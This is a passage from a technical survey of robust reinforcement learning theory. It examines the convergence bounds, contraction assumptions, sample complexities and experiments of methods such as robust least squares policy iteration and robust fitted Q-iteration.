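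The robust equation replaces the average with its infimum over the uncertainty set. The worst distribution depends on the values, so the right-hand side is not linear in them. Suppose there are two possible next states, and the chance of the first can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The worst-case average is 0.3 if their values are 1 and 0, and also 0.3 if their values are 0 and 1. Adding the two cases gives values of 1 and 1, whose worst-case average is 1, not the 0.6 that linearity would require. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, noted that this rules out solving for w by matrix inversion, so they applied the fit repeatedly instead. Their method solved a planning problem, in which the uncertainty sets are known and a program can compute the infimum from them.

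Panaganti and Kalathil wanted to learn from samples of the nominal model without knowing p°. The way to do this is to split the infimum into two parts:

inf over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′) = Σ p°(s′)V(s′) + σ_s(V)

The first part is an ordinary average, which sampled next states can estimate. The second part, σ_s(V), is the effect of the worst permitted deviation from p°. In the example with values 1 and 0 and a nominal chance of 0.5, the first part is 0.5 and the second is −0.2. In its simplest form, the update is then

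w ← w + η B⁻¹ · average of φ(s) · [r + γ(φ(s′) · w + σ_s(w)) − φ(s) · w]

where the average runs over the transitions seen so far, η is a step size, σ_s(w) is the deviation term for the values that w implies, and B is the average of the matrix φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ. The square bracket is the difference between the robust one-step target and the current estimate. Without σ_s(w), this would be a standard least-squares update.

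The full algorithm combines targets that look one or more steps ahead, with weights that fall by a factor λ per step. Looking further ahead often speeds up learning, but the exact robust version nests one infimum inside another. A two-step target, for example, needs the worst case over second steps for every possible first step, and this can't be computed from a single recorded trajectory for the branches it did not take. Panaganti and Kalathil therefore use an approximate operator. The trajectory follows the nominal model, and each step has its own one-step correction σ_s, computed from the current weights. The approximate operator differs from the exact multi-step operator for most values of V, but it has the same solution if the uncertainty set is exact, because the true robust values satisfy the one-step equation at every state along the trajectory.

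The algorithm also approximates the set itself. A deviation must not make any probability negative or larger than one, but checking this requires p°, so the algorithm uses a substitute set that omits the check. This idea comes from *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017). The number ρ measures how far the substitute extends beyond the true set.

Even with this substitute, the program needs σ_s(w), which depends on the values of all the states to which the adversary might shift probability. For example, if the deviations must sum to zero and can have a Euclidean length of up to r, then σ_s(V) is −r times the length of the vector V after subtracting its mean. This formula doesn't include p°, but it includes the value of every state. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy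 and Srikant, 2025) reports that other researchers have observed that several methods of this period, including this one, explicitly or implicitly assume an oracle that approximately evaluates the robust Bellman operator. The phrase "without an explicit model of the transitions" is therefore accurate about p° but not about the minimisation over the set.

### The theorem

For a set that is sa-rectangular, Theorem 3 of the paper says that

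lim sup over k of ‖V* − V_{π_k}‖ ≤ 2√(C₁C₂) · c/(1 − c)³ · δ

The terms are as follows.

- V_{π_k} is the true robust value of the policy after k rounds, not the algorithm's estimate of it, so the left side is the optimality gap. The norm ‖·‖ is a weighted root mean square over states. If it is 0.01, the gap in a state with a weight of 0.0001 may still be as large as 1.
- δ is the error of the linear features: the distance between the true robust values of the policies that training produces and the closest values that any choice of w can represent. It concerns all of these policies, so features that happen to represent V* perfectly can still have a large δ.
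- c is the factor by which the approximate operator brings two sets of values closer together. The theorem requires c < 1.
- C₁ and C₂ allow for differences between distributions over states. The fit is most accurate in states that are common in the data, but the gap also depends on the states that the best policy and the learned policies visit. A product of 1 is the favourable case.

If there is one feature for every entry of the table, δ and the bound are both zero. With fewer features, the gap may not shrink to zero however long training runs, but the theorem bounds the gap that remains.

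The stationarity theorem for gradient ascent bounds the size of the gradient and does not involve V*. A simplified proof shows how V* enters the guarantee for the learned policy. The proof measures errors by their largest value over the states and assumes that the uncertainty set is exact.

1. The fitted values V̂ satisfy V̂ = ΠTV̂, where T here is the robust operator for the current policy and Π is the least-squares fit. The true robust values satisfy V = TV. The distance from V to V̂ is then at most δ plus c times that same distance, so the evaluation error ε is at most δ/(1 − c).
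2. The new policy takes the best action according to V̂. Since V̂ is off by at most ε, the action looks at most 2cε worse, one step ahead, than the action that is best according to the true values.
3. The best action according to the true values defines the full robust Bellman operator, the one with a maximum over actions. Its fixed point is V*, and it shrinks the distance to V* by at least the factor c. Together with the second step, this gives

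gap after the next round ≤ c · (gap now) + 2cε/(1 − c)

A large gap therefore cannot persist. For c = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, a gap of 10 falls to at most 8.08 after one round and 6.54 after two, and the bounds converge to 2cε/(1 − c)² = 0.4. Substituting δ/(1 − c) for ε gives the theorem's formula with C₁C₂ = 1. Two of the three factors of 1/(1 − c) come from the repeated improvement steps and the third from the fit.

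### Why the bound uses a limit superior

The sequence of policies may not converge. Approximate values for one policy can make a second policy look better, and approximate values for the second can make the first look better again. Panaganti and Kalathil give this effect, called policy chattering, as the reason for using the limit superior of the gap. The limit superior is the highest level to which the gap keeps returning, so if the gap alternates between 0.1 and 0.3 forever, it is 0.3.

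A bound on the limit superior applies to every sufficiently late policy, up to an arbitrarily small margin, unlike the bound on the average in the stationarity theorem. So if an engineer stops after enough rounds and saves the last policy, the guarantee covers that policy.

Theorem 3 gives no number for "enough" policy updates, but a version in the supplement bounds the gap after a finite number K of them. Such a bound has to account for a poor starting policy as well as the evaluation errors. In the simplified argument, the starting policy contributes c^K times the initial gap. With γ = 0.4 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 1.67. For c = 0.8, this term therefore drops below 0.01 after 23 updates, so the number of policy updates is not the main concern.

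Panaganti and Kalathil proved that the evaluation step converges, but their proof uses stochastic approximation, a theory of noisy updates with shrinking steps, and applies only in the limit of infinitely many transitions. So even with a finite K, the theorem does not bound how many transitions each of the 23 evaluations would need before its weights were accurate enough.

### What keeps the evaluation stable

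All of this depends on c being below 1, which does not follow from the ordinary contraction property. The robust Bellman operator shrinks the largest difference between two sets of values. The least-squares fit does not increase their weighted root-mean-square difference, but it can increase the largest one. Applying the operator and then the fit may therefore not shrink the difference by either measure.

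An invented example with two states, A and B, shows the result. All rewards, and therefore all true values, are zero. There is one feature, equal to 1 in A and 2 in B, so the estimated values are w and 2w. In the nominal model, each state leads to A or B with probability 1/2, but the adversary can choose the next state freely. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If w is negative, B has the lower estimated value, so the adversary always chooses it, and the target in both states is 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w. The least-squares fit to two equal targets y is w = 0.6y, so each round multiplies the weight by 1.08. If the weight starts at −0.1, it reaches about −220 after 100 rounds, although the correct weight is 0.

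To exclude such cases, Tamar and colleagues introduced an assumption that Panaganti and Kalathil's analysis also relies on, in the latter paper as Assumption 2. There must be a number β below 1 such that, for every distribution p in the uncertainty set and every next state s′,

γ p(s′) ≤ β p°(s′)

The adversary may then raise a probability only slightly above its nominal value, so the discounted worst-case difference between two sets of values is at most β times their average absolute difference under the nominal model. A step in the nominal model leaves the long-run frequencies of the states unchanged, so if these frequencies serve as the weights, the robust operator shrinks the root-mean-square difference to at most β times its previous size. The fit does not increase this difference when it is measured with the same weights, so the two steps together still shrink it.

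Tamar and colleagues conceded that the assumption "may appear quite restrictive", especially when the discount factor is close to 1, and knew of no way to relax it for general features. Their supplement shows that the repeated fit may diverge even if the assumption fails in only one state and that state's value is stored exactly. However, the assumption is unnecessary for formulas that average stored values, because such a fit cannot increase the largest difference either.

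Tamar and colleagues also found an exception for terminal states, at which the episode ends and no further reward follows. In the earlier example, the machine breaks down with a nominal probability of 0.1 per step and a worst-case probability of 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the assumption would require 0.9 · 0.2 ≤ β · 0.1, or β ≥ 1.8. If a breakdown ends the episode, only the chance of continuing to run matters. That chance is 0.9 in the nominal model and at most 0.95 in the set, so β = 0.95 is enough. They used this exception in their test problem, the pricing of financial options, where the holder's main decision is when to stop.

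### Discount factors below one half

For the approximate operator, Panaganti and Kalathil's contraction factor is

c = (β(2 − λ) + ργ)/(1 − βλ)

The following arithmetic is not in the paper. If the uncertainty set is known exactly, ρ is zero, and the condition c < 1 becomes 2β − βλ < 1 − βλ, which simplifies to β < 1/2 for every λ. If the set is inexact, the condition is stricter, 2β + ργ < 1. Summing the inequality γp(s′) ≤ βp°(s′) over all next states gives γ ≤ β, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The theorem therefore applies only to discount factors below 1/2.

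With such a discount factor, the discounted sum of all rewards from ten steps ahead onwards is less than 0.002 if each reward is at most 1. In a balancing task that gives a reward of 1 per step while the pole stays up, a policy that lets the pole fall after ten steps would be nearly optimal.

Within this range, the bound is often too large to be informative. For example, if γ = β = 0.4, λ = 0 and C₁C₂ = 1, then c = 0.8 and the multiplier of δ is 2 · 0.8/0.2³ = 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1.67, so the bound is informative only when δ is below about 0.008, or half a percent of that return. A larger λ reduces the multiplier. With λ = 0.9, it is about 45, and the bound is informative for δ up to about 0.037.

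These figures still make the theorem look stronger than it is, because they assume γ = β, which leaves the adversary no freedom. The adversary can raise a probability by at most the factor β/γ. When γ = β, no probability can exceed its nominal value, and since the probabilities sum to one, every p in the set equals p°. So β has to be larger than γ for the problem to be robust at all. The table gives some combinations, again for an exact set, λ = 0, C₁C₂ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1.

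| γ | β | Largest permitted rise in a probability | Multiplier of δ | δ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | None | 200 | 0.008 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 20% | 30,000 | 0.00006 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 100% | 200 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 100% | 3.7 | 0.3 |

The bound leaves a comfortable margin only in the last row, where a reward one step ahead counts for a tenth as much as an immediate one. A user also usually can't check whether δ is small enough, because δ is a distance from the true robust values, which the algorithm is trying to estimate.

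Part of the problem lies in the proof. When λ = 0 and the set is exact, the approximate operator is the one-step robust operator, for which Tamar and colleagues' argument gives a contraction factor of β. The formula gives 2β, the result of bounding the nominal average and the deviation by β each and adding the bounds. Roy and colleagues' contraction condition for their own operator was also less strict, allowing discount factors up to about 0.71 with an exact set. They wrote that their version of the assumption "might appear artificially restrictive" but that the proof requires it.

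If β could replace c throughout the theorem, the limit of 1/2 would disappear, but long horizons would remain difficult. β must stay below 1, so at γ = 0.95 the adversary could raise no probability by more than about 5%. Even allowing a rise of 1% requires β ≈ 0.96, which makes the multiplier about 30,000, when returns are at most 20. Removing the contraction assumption requires a different algorithm, such as the one Mandal and colleagues analysed for discount factors up to 1.

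Whatever the discount factor, the inequality also requires p(s′) to be zero wherever p°(s′) is zero, which is a problem in physical simulators. The standard simulated cart-pole is deterministic, so a push in a given state leads to exactly one next state. With a longer pole, the same push leads to a slightly different state, to which the nominal model assigns probability zero. In a deterministic simulator, the assumption therefore rules out changes of length, mass or gravity, however small. The assumption suits problems in which the possible outcomes stay the same and only their frequencies change, such as a motor that fails more often than expected.

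### The experiments

Panaganti and Kalathil tested the algorithm on three standard control tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to drive back and forth to get out of a valley, and in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip above a given height. They trained the policies in the nominal model, then tested them over 100 runs in each of several environments with changed parameters, such as gravity, the force of a push or the length of the pole.

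In these tests, robust least squares policy iteration performed about as well as the soft-robust neural methods of Derman and colleagues, which no theorem covers. This is a respectable result for a linear formula. The tests compare returns in particular altered environments, so they don't measure the quantities in the theorem, which are the worst case over an uncertainty set and the distance from V*.

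Nor did any of the experiments meet the theorem's conditions, judging by the discount factors.

| Problem | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.95 |
| MountainCar | 0.95 |
| Acrobot | 0.98 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid) | 0.99 |
| A small chain of states | 0.9 |

All of these are far above 1/2, so the good results are evidence about the algorithm but not about the guarantee. No theorem bounded the gap for the linear method or its neural competitors on the problems where people measured their performance.

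Panaganti and Kalathil remark that their method converged even when the assumption on the discount factor did not hold. This is plausible, because the assumption is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the example with states A and B, suppose that the adversary can raise the probability of either state to at most q. If the weight w is negative, each round multiplies it by 0.54(1 + q). The assumption holds for some β < 1 only if q is below 0.56, but the weight shrinks towards the correct value of zero as long as q is below 0.85. For q between 0.56 and 0.85, the evaluation therefore converges even though the theorem does not apply. Above 0.85 it diverges, and an engineer who does not know the adversary's exact effect on the fitted values would have to run the algorithm to find out which case applies.

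Convergence when the theorem's assumptions don't hold is also a weaker finding than the theorem's conclusion. It shows only that the evaluation has reached some solution of the fitted equation. Tamar and colleagues noted a similar situation in ordinary reinforcement learning from data collected by another policy. Some algorithms there converge to a solution of the fitted equation even when the contraction property fails, but little can be said about the quality of that solution, so Tamar and colleagues did not pursue the approach for robust problems.

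## How far do such guarantees reach today?

The theorem for robust least squares policy iteration applies only to discount factors below one half and assumes that each evaluation uses infinitely many transitions. Newer theorems remove both restrictions. Most of them guarantee that, after N samples from the nominal model, the algorithm returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for unlucky samples. They also give the required N, called the algorithm's sample complexity. In most results it grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many samples. Published sample complexities usually omit constants and logarithms, so numbers computed from them are only rough orders of magnitude.

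### A simulator that can start anywhere

Learning is easiest if the learner can start a simulator in any state and observe the next state after any action as often as it likes. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result by Shi and colleagues for this case. For each state and action, the uncertainty set contains all distributions within total variation distance σ of the nominal one, so the adversary can shift a probability of up to σ from some next states to others. The method estimates the transition probabilities from samples and applies robust dynamic programming to the estimated model. It needs about

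|S||A| / (ε² · (1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, σ})

samples, and up to logarithms no method can need fewer in the worst case.

For 100 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 10 million samples, and with σ close to zero it is 20 million. The robust problem is easier than the ordinary one because the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst state with probability σ in every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of two states then differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)), which is about 3.6 here, compared with 10 without an adversary. This smaller range makes each sampled next-state value less noisy.

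### A fixed dataset

Often the learner has no simulator and must work from a record of past operation. Fitted Q-iteration, the standard method for such data, repeatedly uses the current value estimates to compute a one-step target for every recorded transition, then fits a new function to these targets by regression. The robust version needs the worst-case average value over next states, but the record contains only next states from the nominal model.

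A reformulation known as duality solves this problem. For example, a χ² uncertainty set of size σ contains the distributions p with Σ (p(s′) − p°(s′))²/p°(s′) ≤ σ, where p° is the nominal distribution. Mandal and colleagues use the following formula for the worst-case average of V over this set:

max over η of [ η − √(1 + σ) · √( E[ max(η − V(s′), 0)² ] ) ]

The formula replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number η, and the expectation E uses only p°. Suppose two next states with values 1 and 0 are equally likely in the nominal model. With σ = 0.16, the adversary can set the probability of the state with value 1 anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so the worst-case average is 0.3. The formula reaches its maximum at η = 1.75, where it also gives 0.3.

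The best η depends on the state and action, and searching for it separately for each of millions of pairs would take too long. Panaganti and colleagues (2022) avoided this with robust fitted Q-iteration, which learns a second function g(s, a) that predicts the best η. Each round runs two regressions, one for g and one for the values. Neither has to be linear, which made it possible to use general function classes. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, build on this method and describe its main limitation, that the dataset must cover all relevant states and actions. If a car's driving data contain no braking on ice, every value for braking on ice fits the data equally well.

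For linear formulas with n features and N recorded trajectories, Ghosh and colleagues cite errors of order √(n/N) or √(n³/N), depending on how well the data cover the problem. With ten features, the second error is ten times the first.

### Learning while acting

In the online setting, the learner chooses a policy for each episode, runs it in the nominal environment and uses the result to choose the next policy. The usual measure of success is the regret, which adds up the optimality gaps of all K policies:

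Regret(K) = Σ (V* − V_{π_k}), summed over k = 1, …, K

These are the losses the agent's policies would have incurred in their worst environments. The agent does not incur them during training, because it acts in the nominal environment.

A bound on the regret yields a good policy. If the regret is at most c√K, the average gap is at most c/√K, and so is the expected gap of a policy drawn at random from the K policies. If c = 20, this bound falls to 0.1 after 40,000 episodes. A single draw may be worse, but the probability that its gap exceeds 0.2 is at most one half. Ghadimi and Lan's method also returns a random point from the run, but their theorem averages squared slopes instead of gaps.

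Ghosh and colleagues prove such a regret bound for general function classes. Their episodes last H steps without discounting, so returns range from 0 to H. The designer provides a class F of candidate value functions and a class G of candidates for g. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible candidates, which at first is all of F, and repeats these steps:

1. Among the plausible candidates, it selects the one that predicts the highest return from the starting state.
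2. It runs the policy that is best according to this candidate for one episode and stores the transitions.
3. For each candidate, it finds the g in G with the lowest loss on the data and computes the robust one-step targets.
4. It keeps only the candidates whose squared error on these targets is within a tolerance β of the lowest error that any function in F achieves.

The tolerance is large enough that the true optimal values remain in the set with high probability, so the selected candidate predicts a return of at least V*. If its policy doesn't achieve that return, the prediction was too high, and the candidate's values differ from its one-step targets in some state. The algorithm uses data from that state to detect the error and discard the candidate.

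How long this takes depends on how often a candidate can fit all past data and still be wrong about the next policy. To measure this, Ghosh and colleagues define the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension d. Let the residual ξ of a candidate be its values minus its robust one-step targets. A distribution μ over states and actions depends on earlier distributions μ₁, …, μ_n if every candidate's residual satisfies

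|E_μ[ξ]| ≤ ε + √( Σ E_{μ_i}[ξ]² )

A distribution depends on earlier ones if any candidate that was nearly right on average under each of them must also be nearly right under the new one. The dimension d is the length of the longest sequence of distributions, each produced by a candidate's policy, in which none depends on its predecessors. For a table, d is at most about |S||A|, because an error in one entry need not show up in any other. If the transitions are linear in n known features, d is about n.

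For total variation sets, the resulting number of samples is

H⁵ · min{H, 1/σ}² · d · log(|F||G|) / ε²

The formula does not include the numbers of states and actions, but they can affect its value through d and the sizes of the two classes.

The corresponding rate for Kullback-Leibler sets cannot be correct as printed. In the tabular case it is H⁵σ²|S|²|A|²/ε², which falls to zero as σ does, even though the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which still requires data. The paper's comparison table also lists a lower bound of H⁵|S||A|/(p_min · σ²ε²), where p_min is the smallest nominal transition probability. For σ = 0.2 and p_min = 0.01, the claimed rate is below this bound whenever there are fewer than about 60,000 state-action pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

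### One continuing trajectory

In a chemical plant that runs day and night, the learner can neither reset the process nor choose the policy, so it sees only a single long trajectory under a fixed behaviour policy. Jiao and Li (revised October 2026) treat this case for tabular problems with total variation uncertainty sets. Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which after every transition moves the entry Q(s, a) a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

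The robust version needs a next state from the worst-case distribution, and Jiao and Li found a simple way to produce one from a nominal sample. If the observed next state is in the best fraction σ of outcomes, the algorithm replaces it with the worst state in the table. Otherwise it keeps the observed state. Suppose the next states have values 10, 5 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and σ = 0.2. The algorithm replaces every 10 with a 0, and the average falls from 4.5 to 2.5, the exact worst case. The algorithm has to estimate the threshold for "best" from the same trajectory, and the threshold shifts as the values change, so the algorithm works in stages and uses the thresholds estimated in each stage for the next one.

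With high probability, every entry of the final table is within ε of the optimal robust value after about

1/(μ_min · ε² · (1 − γ)³ · max{1 − γ, σ}) + t_mix/(μ_min · (1 − γ))

transitions. Here μ_min is the share of time that the trajectory spends on its rarest state-action pair, and t_mix is roughly the number of steps until the starting state no longer matters. The first term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is unavoidable for Q-learning in ordinary problems and, Jiao and Li conjecture, in robust ones too. An earlier bound for χ² sets grew as 1/μ_min⁹. The algorithm also saves memory, because it stores a few numbers per state-action pair instead of a full transition model. For 10,000 states and ten actions, the model would have a billion entries.

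This theorem bounds the error of the table, not the gap of the policy. Mandal and colleagues give a conversion, similar to the one for dynamic programming, by which an error of e allows a gap of up to 2e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 therefore requires an error of at most 0.005. For the problem with 100 states and two actions, with all state-action pairs equally common, the formula gives about 40 billion transitions. A direct analysis of the policy might need fewer.

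Mandal and colleagues replace the table with a linear formula and use χ² sets. Their theorem holds for every discount factor below 1, but the square root in the dual formula complicates learning. A single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation under the root, but not of the root itself. Taking the root of each sample separately therefore makes the estimated worst case too optimistic, however many samples are used. In the example with η = 1.75, the average is 1.25 instead of 1.35, so the estimated worst case is 0.40 instead of 0.30.

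They remove the root with the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of [ z/(2u) + u/2 ]

For z = 4, the minimum is at u = 2, where the expression equals 2. The expectation z now enters linearly, so single samples give unbiased gradients. The algorithm learns u with a third function. Because the gradients contain 1/u², the algorithm keeps u above a small floor, which adds a bias proportional to the floor. A more accurate result requires a lower floor, which makes the gradients larger and noisier. The theorem therefore requires a trajectory whose length grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

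### What fails without the assumptions

Jiao and Li, Ghosh and colleagues, and Mandal and colleagues all assume sa-rectangular sets in their main theorems. Without rectangularity, the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator may lie below V*, so the learner's estimates can converge to the wrong values however much data it has.

The function class must be rich enough to contain the optimal robust values and, at least approximately, the one-step targets of every function in the class, a property called completeness. The earlier example with states A and B shows why containing the optimal values is not enough. All true values are zero, the estimates are w and 2w, and the adversary chooses the next state freely, which corresponds to a χ² set of size 1. The class contains the true values, at w = 0, but it is not complete. If w is negative, the target is 1.8w in both states, and no weight gives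 both states the same nonzero value.

The plain repeated fit diverged in this example. Mandal and colleagues clip all values to the possible range, here −10 to 10, so their method cannot diverge. But if it starts at w = −0.1, it settles at values of −5.4 and −10 instead of 0, even with unlimited data. Their theorem is still correct, because its bound includes the largest error of the fit, divided by 1 − γ. That error is 3.6 in this example, so the bound allows the values to be off by 36, which is more than the width of the whole range. Mandal and colleagues removed the old restriction on the discount factor, but the difficulty with function approximation remains in this error term.

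The coverage requirement depends on the data setting. For a single trajectory, μ_min must be positive. If the cart-pole's table has 100 million states and two actions, μ_min is at most 5 · 10⁻⁹, however evenly the behaviour policy explores. The bound is then at least 10¹⁴ transitions for γ = 0.9, σ = 0.2 and an error of 0.1.

An online learner can seek out informative states, but only in the nominal environment. Suppose a fault has a nominal probability of one in a million. A Kullback-Leibler set of size 0.2 lets the adversary raise this to about 2%, so the policy's behaviour after the fault affects its robust value. However the learner explores, it sees the fault only about once in a million attempts, so the lower bound for such sets contains p_min. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot use next states whose nominal probability is zero, because otherwise the number of samples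 needed can grow exponentially. Total variation sets violate this condition unless a further assumption holds.

### Exact regressions and neural networks

The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues also has to solve several optimisation problems exactly. It must find the best g for every candidate, the lowest squared error in F, and the most optimistic candidate that remains. Ordinary regression with a linear formula is easy to solve because its loss is convex. For the same reason, Mandal and colleagues designed the objective they maximise for η and u to be concave.

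For a neural network, these problems are not convex. The network in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments has two hidden layers of 128 units and 17,410 parameters. If every parameter could take only two values, F would contain about 10^5,240 functions. The amount of data required is still moderate, because the theorem's bound depends only on the natural logarithm of this number, about 12,000. But an exact search would have to compare all the functions or exploit some structure that nobody has identified.

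In practice, people train the network by gradient descent, and the general theorem then guarantees only a small gradient. So even the algorithm with the global guarantee has the local-optimum problem when its network is trained. A poorly trained g makes the one-step targets too low, because the dual formula takes a maximum and any other η gives a smaller value. In the earlier example, η = 1 gives about 0.24 instead of 0.30. A poor fit of the values can cause errors in either direction.

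A failed search for the most optimistic candidate is more serious. Suppose V* = 10 and gradient training finds a candidate that predicts a value of 6, and its policy does have a robust value of 6. The data match the prediction, so the algorithm gets no signal to keep searching, and the policy's value stays 4 below V*. The proof rules this out only because it assumes that the selected prediction is at least V*.

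Ghosh and colleagues argue that their assumption about G is mild because large networks can approximate any function of the required kind. This supports the claim that the class contains a good g, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

The same difficulty arises without an adversary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, criticise earlier analyses for assuming that training finds the global optimum of a non-convex objective. They add that the Eluder dimension, a relative of the Bellman–Eluder dimension that does not take the environment into account, is at least exponential even for two-layer networks. They analyse actual gradient steps and prove fast convergence to the optimal values, but their theorem requires a network that can represent those values exactly, independent samples, and starting weights close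 enough to the correct ones. More random exploration enlarges the region of suitable starting weights but slows convergence. An engineer cannot check whether the starting weights lie in that region without knowing the correct weights.

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, face an even harder optimisation problem. Their algorithm learns a model of an environment in which an adversary also acts, and it must maximise return while satisfying a safety constraint. In every episode, it must find the policy that does best against the worst adversary in the most favourable plausible model. Their theorem shows that the average gap tends to zero if this problem is solved exactly each time. They write that such problems "are hard to solve directly", and they use an approximate solution in their experiments.

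Its regret bound also contains a factor C^H, where H is the episode length and C depends on how sharply the dynamics and the policies can change between neighbouring states. If the constants that limit these changes are 1 for the dynamics and both policies, C is at least 3.46, and the factor exceeds 60 billion for episodes of 20 steps. The average gap shrinks with more episodes, but the bound gives little information for any number of episodes that someone could run.

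### Stationarity results among the provable methods

Published proofs establish different kinds of guarantees. Mandal and colleagues list the closest earlier theorems in a table with a column for the type of guarantee. One entry is a 2021 method by Wang and Zou, who later proved the policy-gradient theorem for contamination sets. The method learns from a single trajectory with a linear formula, and for this case Wang and Zou prove that it converges to a stationary point of a policy-evaluation objective.

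This differs from a learned-policy guarantee because the method estimates the robust value of a given policy and does not look for a better one. Even a perfect estimate would therefore not bound the policy's optimality gap. The estimate is also not guaranteed to be the best available.

Other results in the table concern the optimal robust values or the learned policy. Liang and colleagues proved convergence to the optimal values for χ² and related sets, but only in the tabular case and only in the limit. Zhou and colleagues bounded the quality of the learned policy after finite time, with function approximation, but under contraction conditions similar to those restricting robust least squares policy iteration.

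### Experiments with neural networks

Ghosh and colleagues tested a neural version of their method on the cart-pole. The neural version uses the same dual formula as the algorithm in the theorem but differs in most other respects.

| Step | Algorithm in the theorem | Program in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a policy | Best action according to the most optimistic plausible candidate | Best action according to the current network, with some random actions |
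| Fitting g | Exact minimum over the class | Gradient steps on small batches |
| Fitting values | Keeps every candidate near the exact minimum | Gradient steps on a pair of networks |
| Policy returned | A random one of all K | The last one |

The theorem therefore does not cover the program. The theorem's sample complexity is also too large for the experiment. Episodes last up to 500 steps, so the factor H⁵ alone is about 3 · 10¹³, while the program trained for at most 250,000 steps.

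The program still did well when the team changed the pole's length to between 25% and 200% of its normal value. Its average returns stayed near the maximum of 500, while the best non-robust method earned between about 330 and 480. These are averages over three training runs, and the team chose the size of the uncertainty set separately for each type of change. The program also beat a tabular method that has near-optimal sample complexity for total variation sets, often by a factor of two or more. That method's guarantee applies to a finite table, whereas the cart-pole's states are continuous.

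It is less clear that protection against other pole lengths explains these results. In the deterministic cart-pole, a total variation set acts like the contamination model. With σ = 0.5, the adversary sends the agent to the worst state half the time. That state is a fallen pole with value 0, so this has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.5. The three non-robust methods in the test did not include an ordinary network trained with that discount factor, which would have been an informative comparison.

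Mandal and colleagues ran two experiments. Their theory covers the first, which used a table for a small grid with a cliff. The error relative to the exact robust solution decreased as expected over 6 million transitions. In the second, which the theory does not cover, they trained neural networks to swing up a pendulum whose motor sometimes pushes in the wrong direction. The nominal probability of a reversal was 10%, and the uncertainty set allowed up to 25%, so the test varied a quantity that the set describes.

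At 25%, the two robust versions earned about 129 and 125 points more than an ordinary network with the same early training, averaged over ten runs (95% intervals 95 to 164 and 86 to 165). Mandal and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover the neural runs, because the features change during training and the networks make the optimisation non-convex. They describe extending the theory to such networks as an open problem.

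## What does the missing guarantee cost in practice?

The guarantees for learned policies do not cover neural networks trained by gradient descent, which engineers use to control robots with many sensors and joints. The optimality gap of these controllers, their shortfall from the best robust return V*, is hard to measure because nobody knows V* for such robots. When the policy receives false observations, however, V* can sometimes be bounded from below. Under a certain condition, it equals the best ordinary return, so the return of any well-trained ordinary policy is a lower bound. Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used this setting to compare ordinary and adversarial training.

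### False readings of the state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the usual formulation of this setting. In state s, the adversary picks a reading ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), typically all states close to s. In their example, a car relies on a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

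In this setting, a policy is optimal only if it has the best worst-case return from every state at once. Such a policy always exists in ordinary problems, but it may not exist when there is an adversary. Suppose an episode lasts one step and starts in state A or B. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right does the reverse. The adversary can show the agent either state as the other, so no policy can guarantee a reward of 1 from both.

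| Policy | Worst case from A | Worst case from B |
|---|---|---|
| Left on reading A, right on reading B | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No policy earns 1 from both states, so none is best everywhere. Randomising can also help, because the coin toss earns at least 1/2 from both states and no deterministic policy does. Zhang and colleagues proved that both effects occur. In their three-state problem, the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack, while choosing actions at random still earns something.

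The optimality gap is still well defined. For example, if episodes start in A with probability 0.6, always going left has the highest average worst-case return, 0.6, and any other policy's gap is 0.6 minus its own average worst-case return.

### When robustness costs nothing

The conflict disappears if every permitted reading has the same best action as the true state. Attacks then do not lower the return of the best ordinary policy, so V* equals that return.

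Li and colleagues consider this condition realistic for most practical tasks. It is plausible for a controller with a few discrete actions. For example, the best push for a cart-pole is the same in most neighbouring states. The condition is less plausible for motors with continuous torque, where the best torque usually changes a little whenever the state does. In the robot experiments, the adversary may shift every sensor reading by up to ε, which is 0.05 to 0.15 depending on the robot. Li and colleagues don't report checking whether the condition holds for these shifts.

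### What the theorem assumes

Even when a single policy is best with and without attacks, training may not find it. For adversarial training, Li and colleagues proved only the stationarity theorem mentioned earlier, which in full reads:

average squared gradient ≤ 4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2L′²δ/μ

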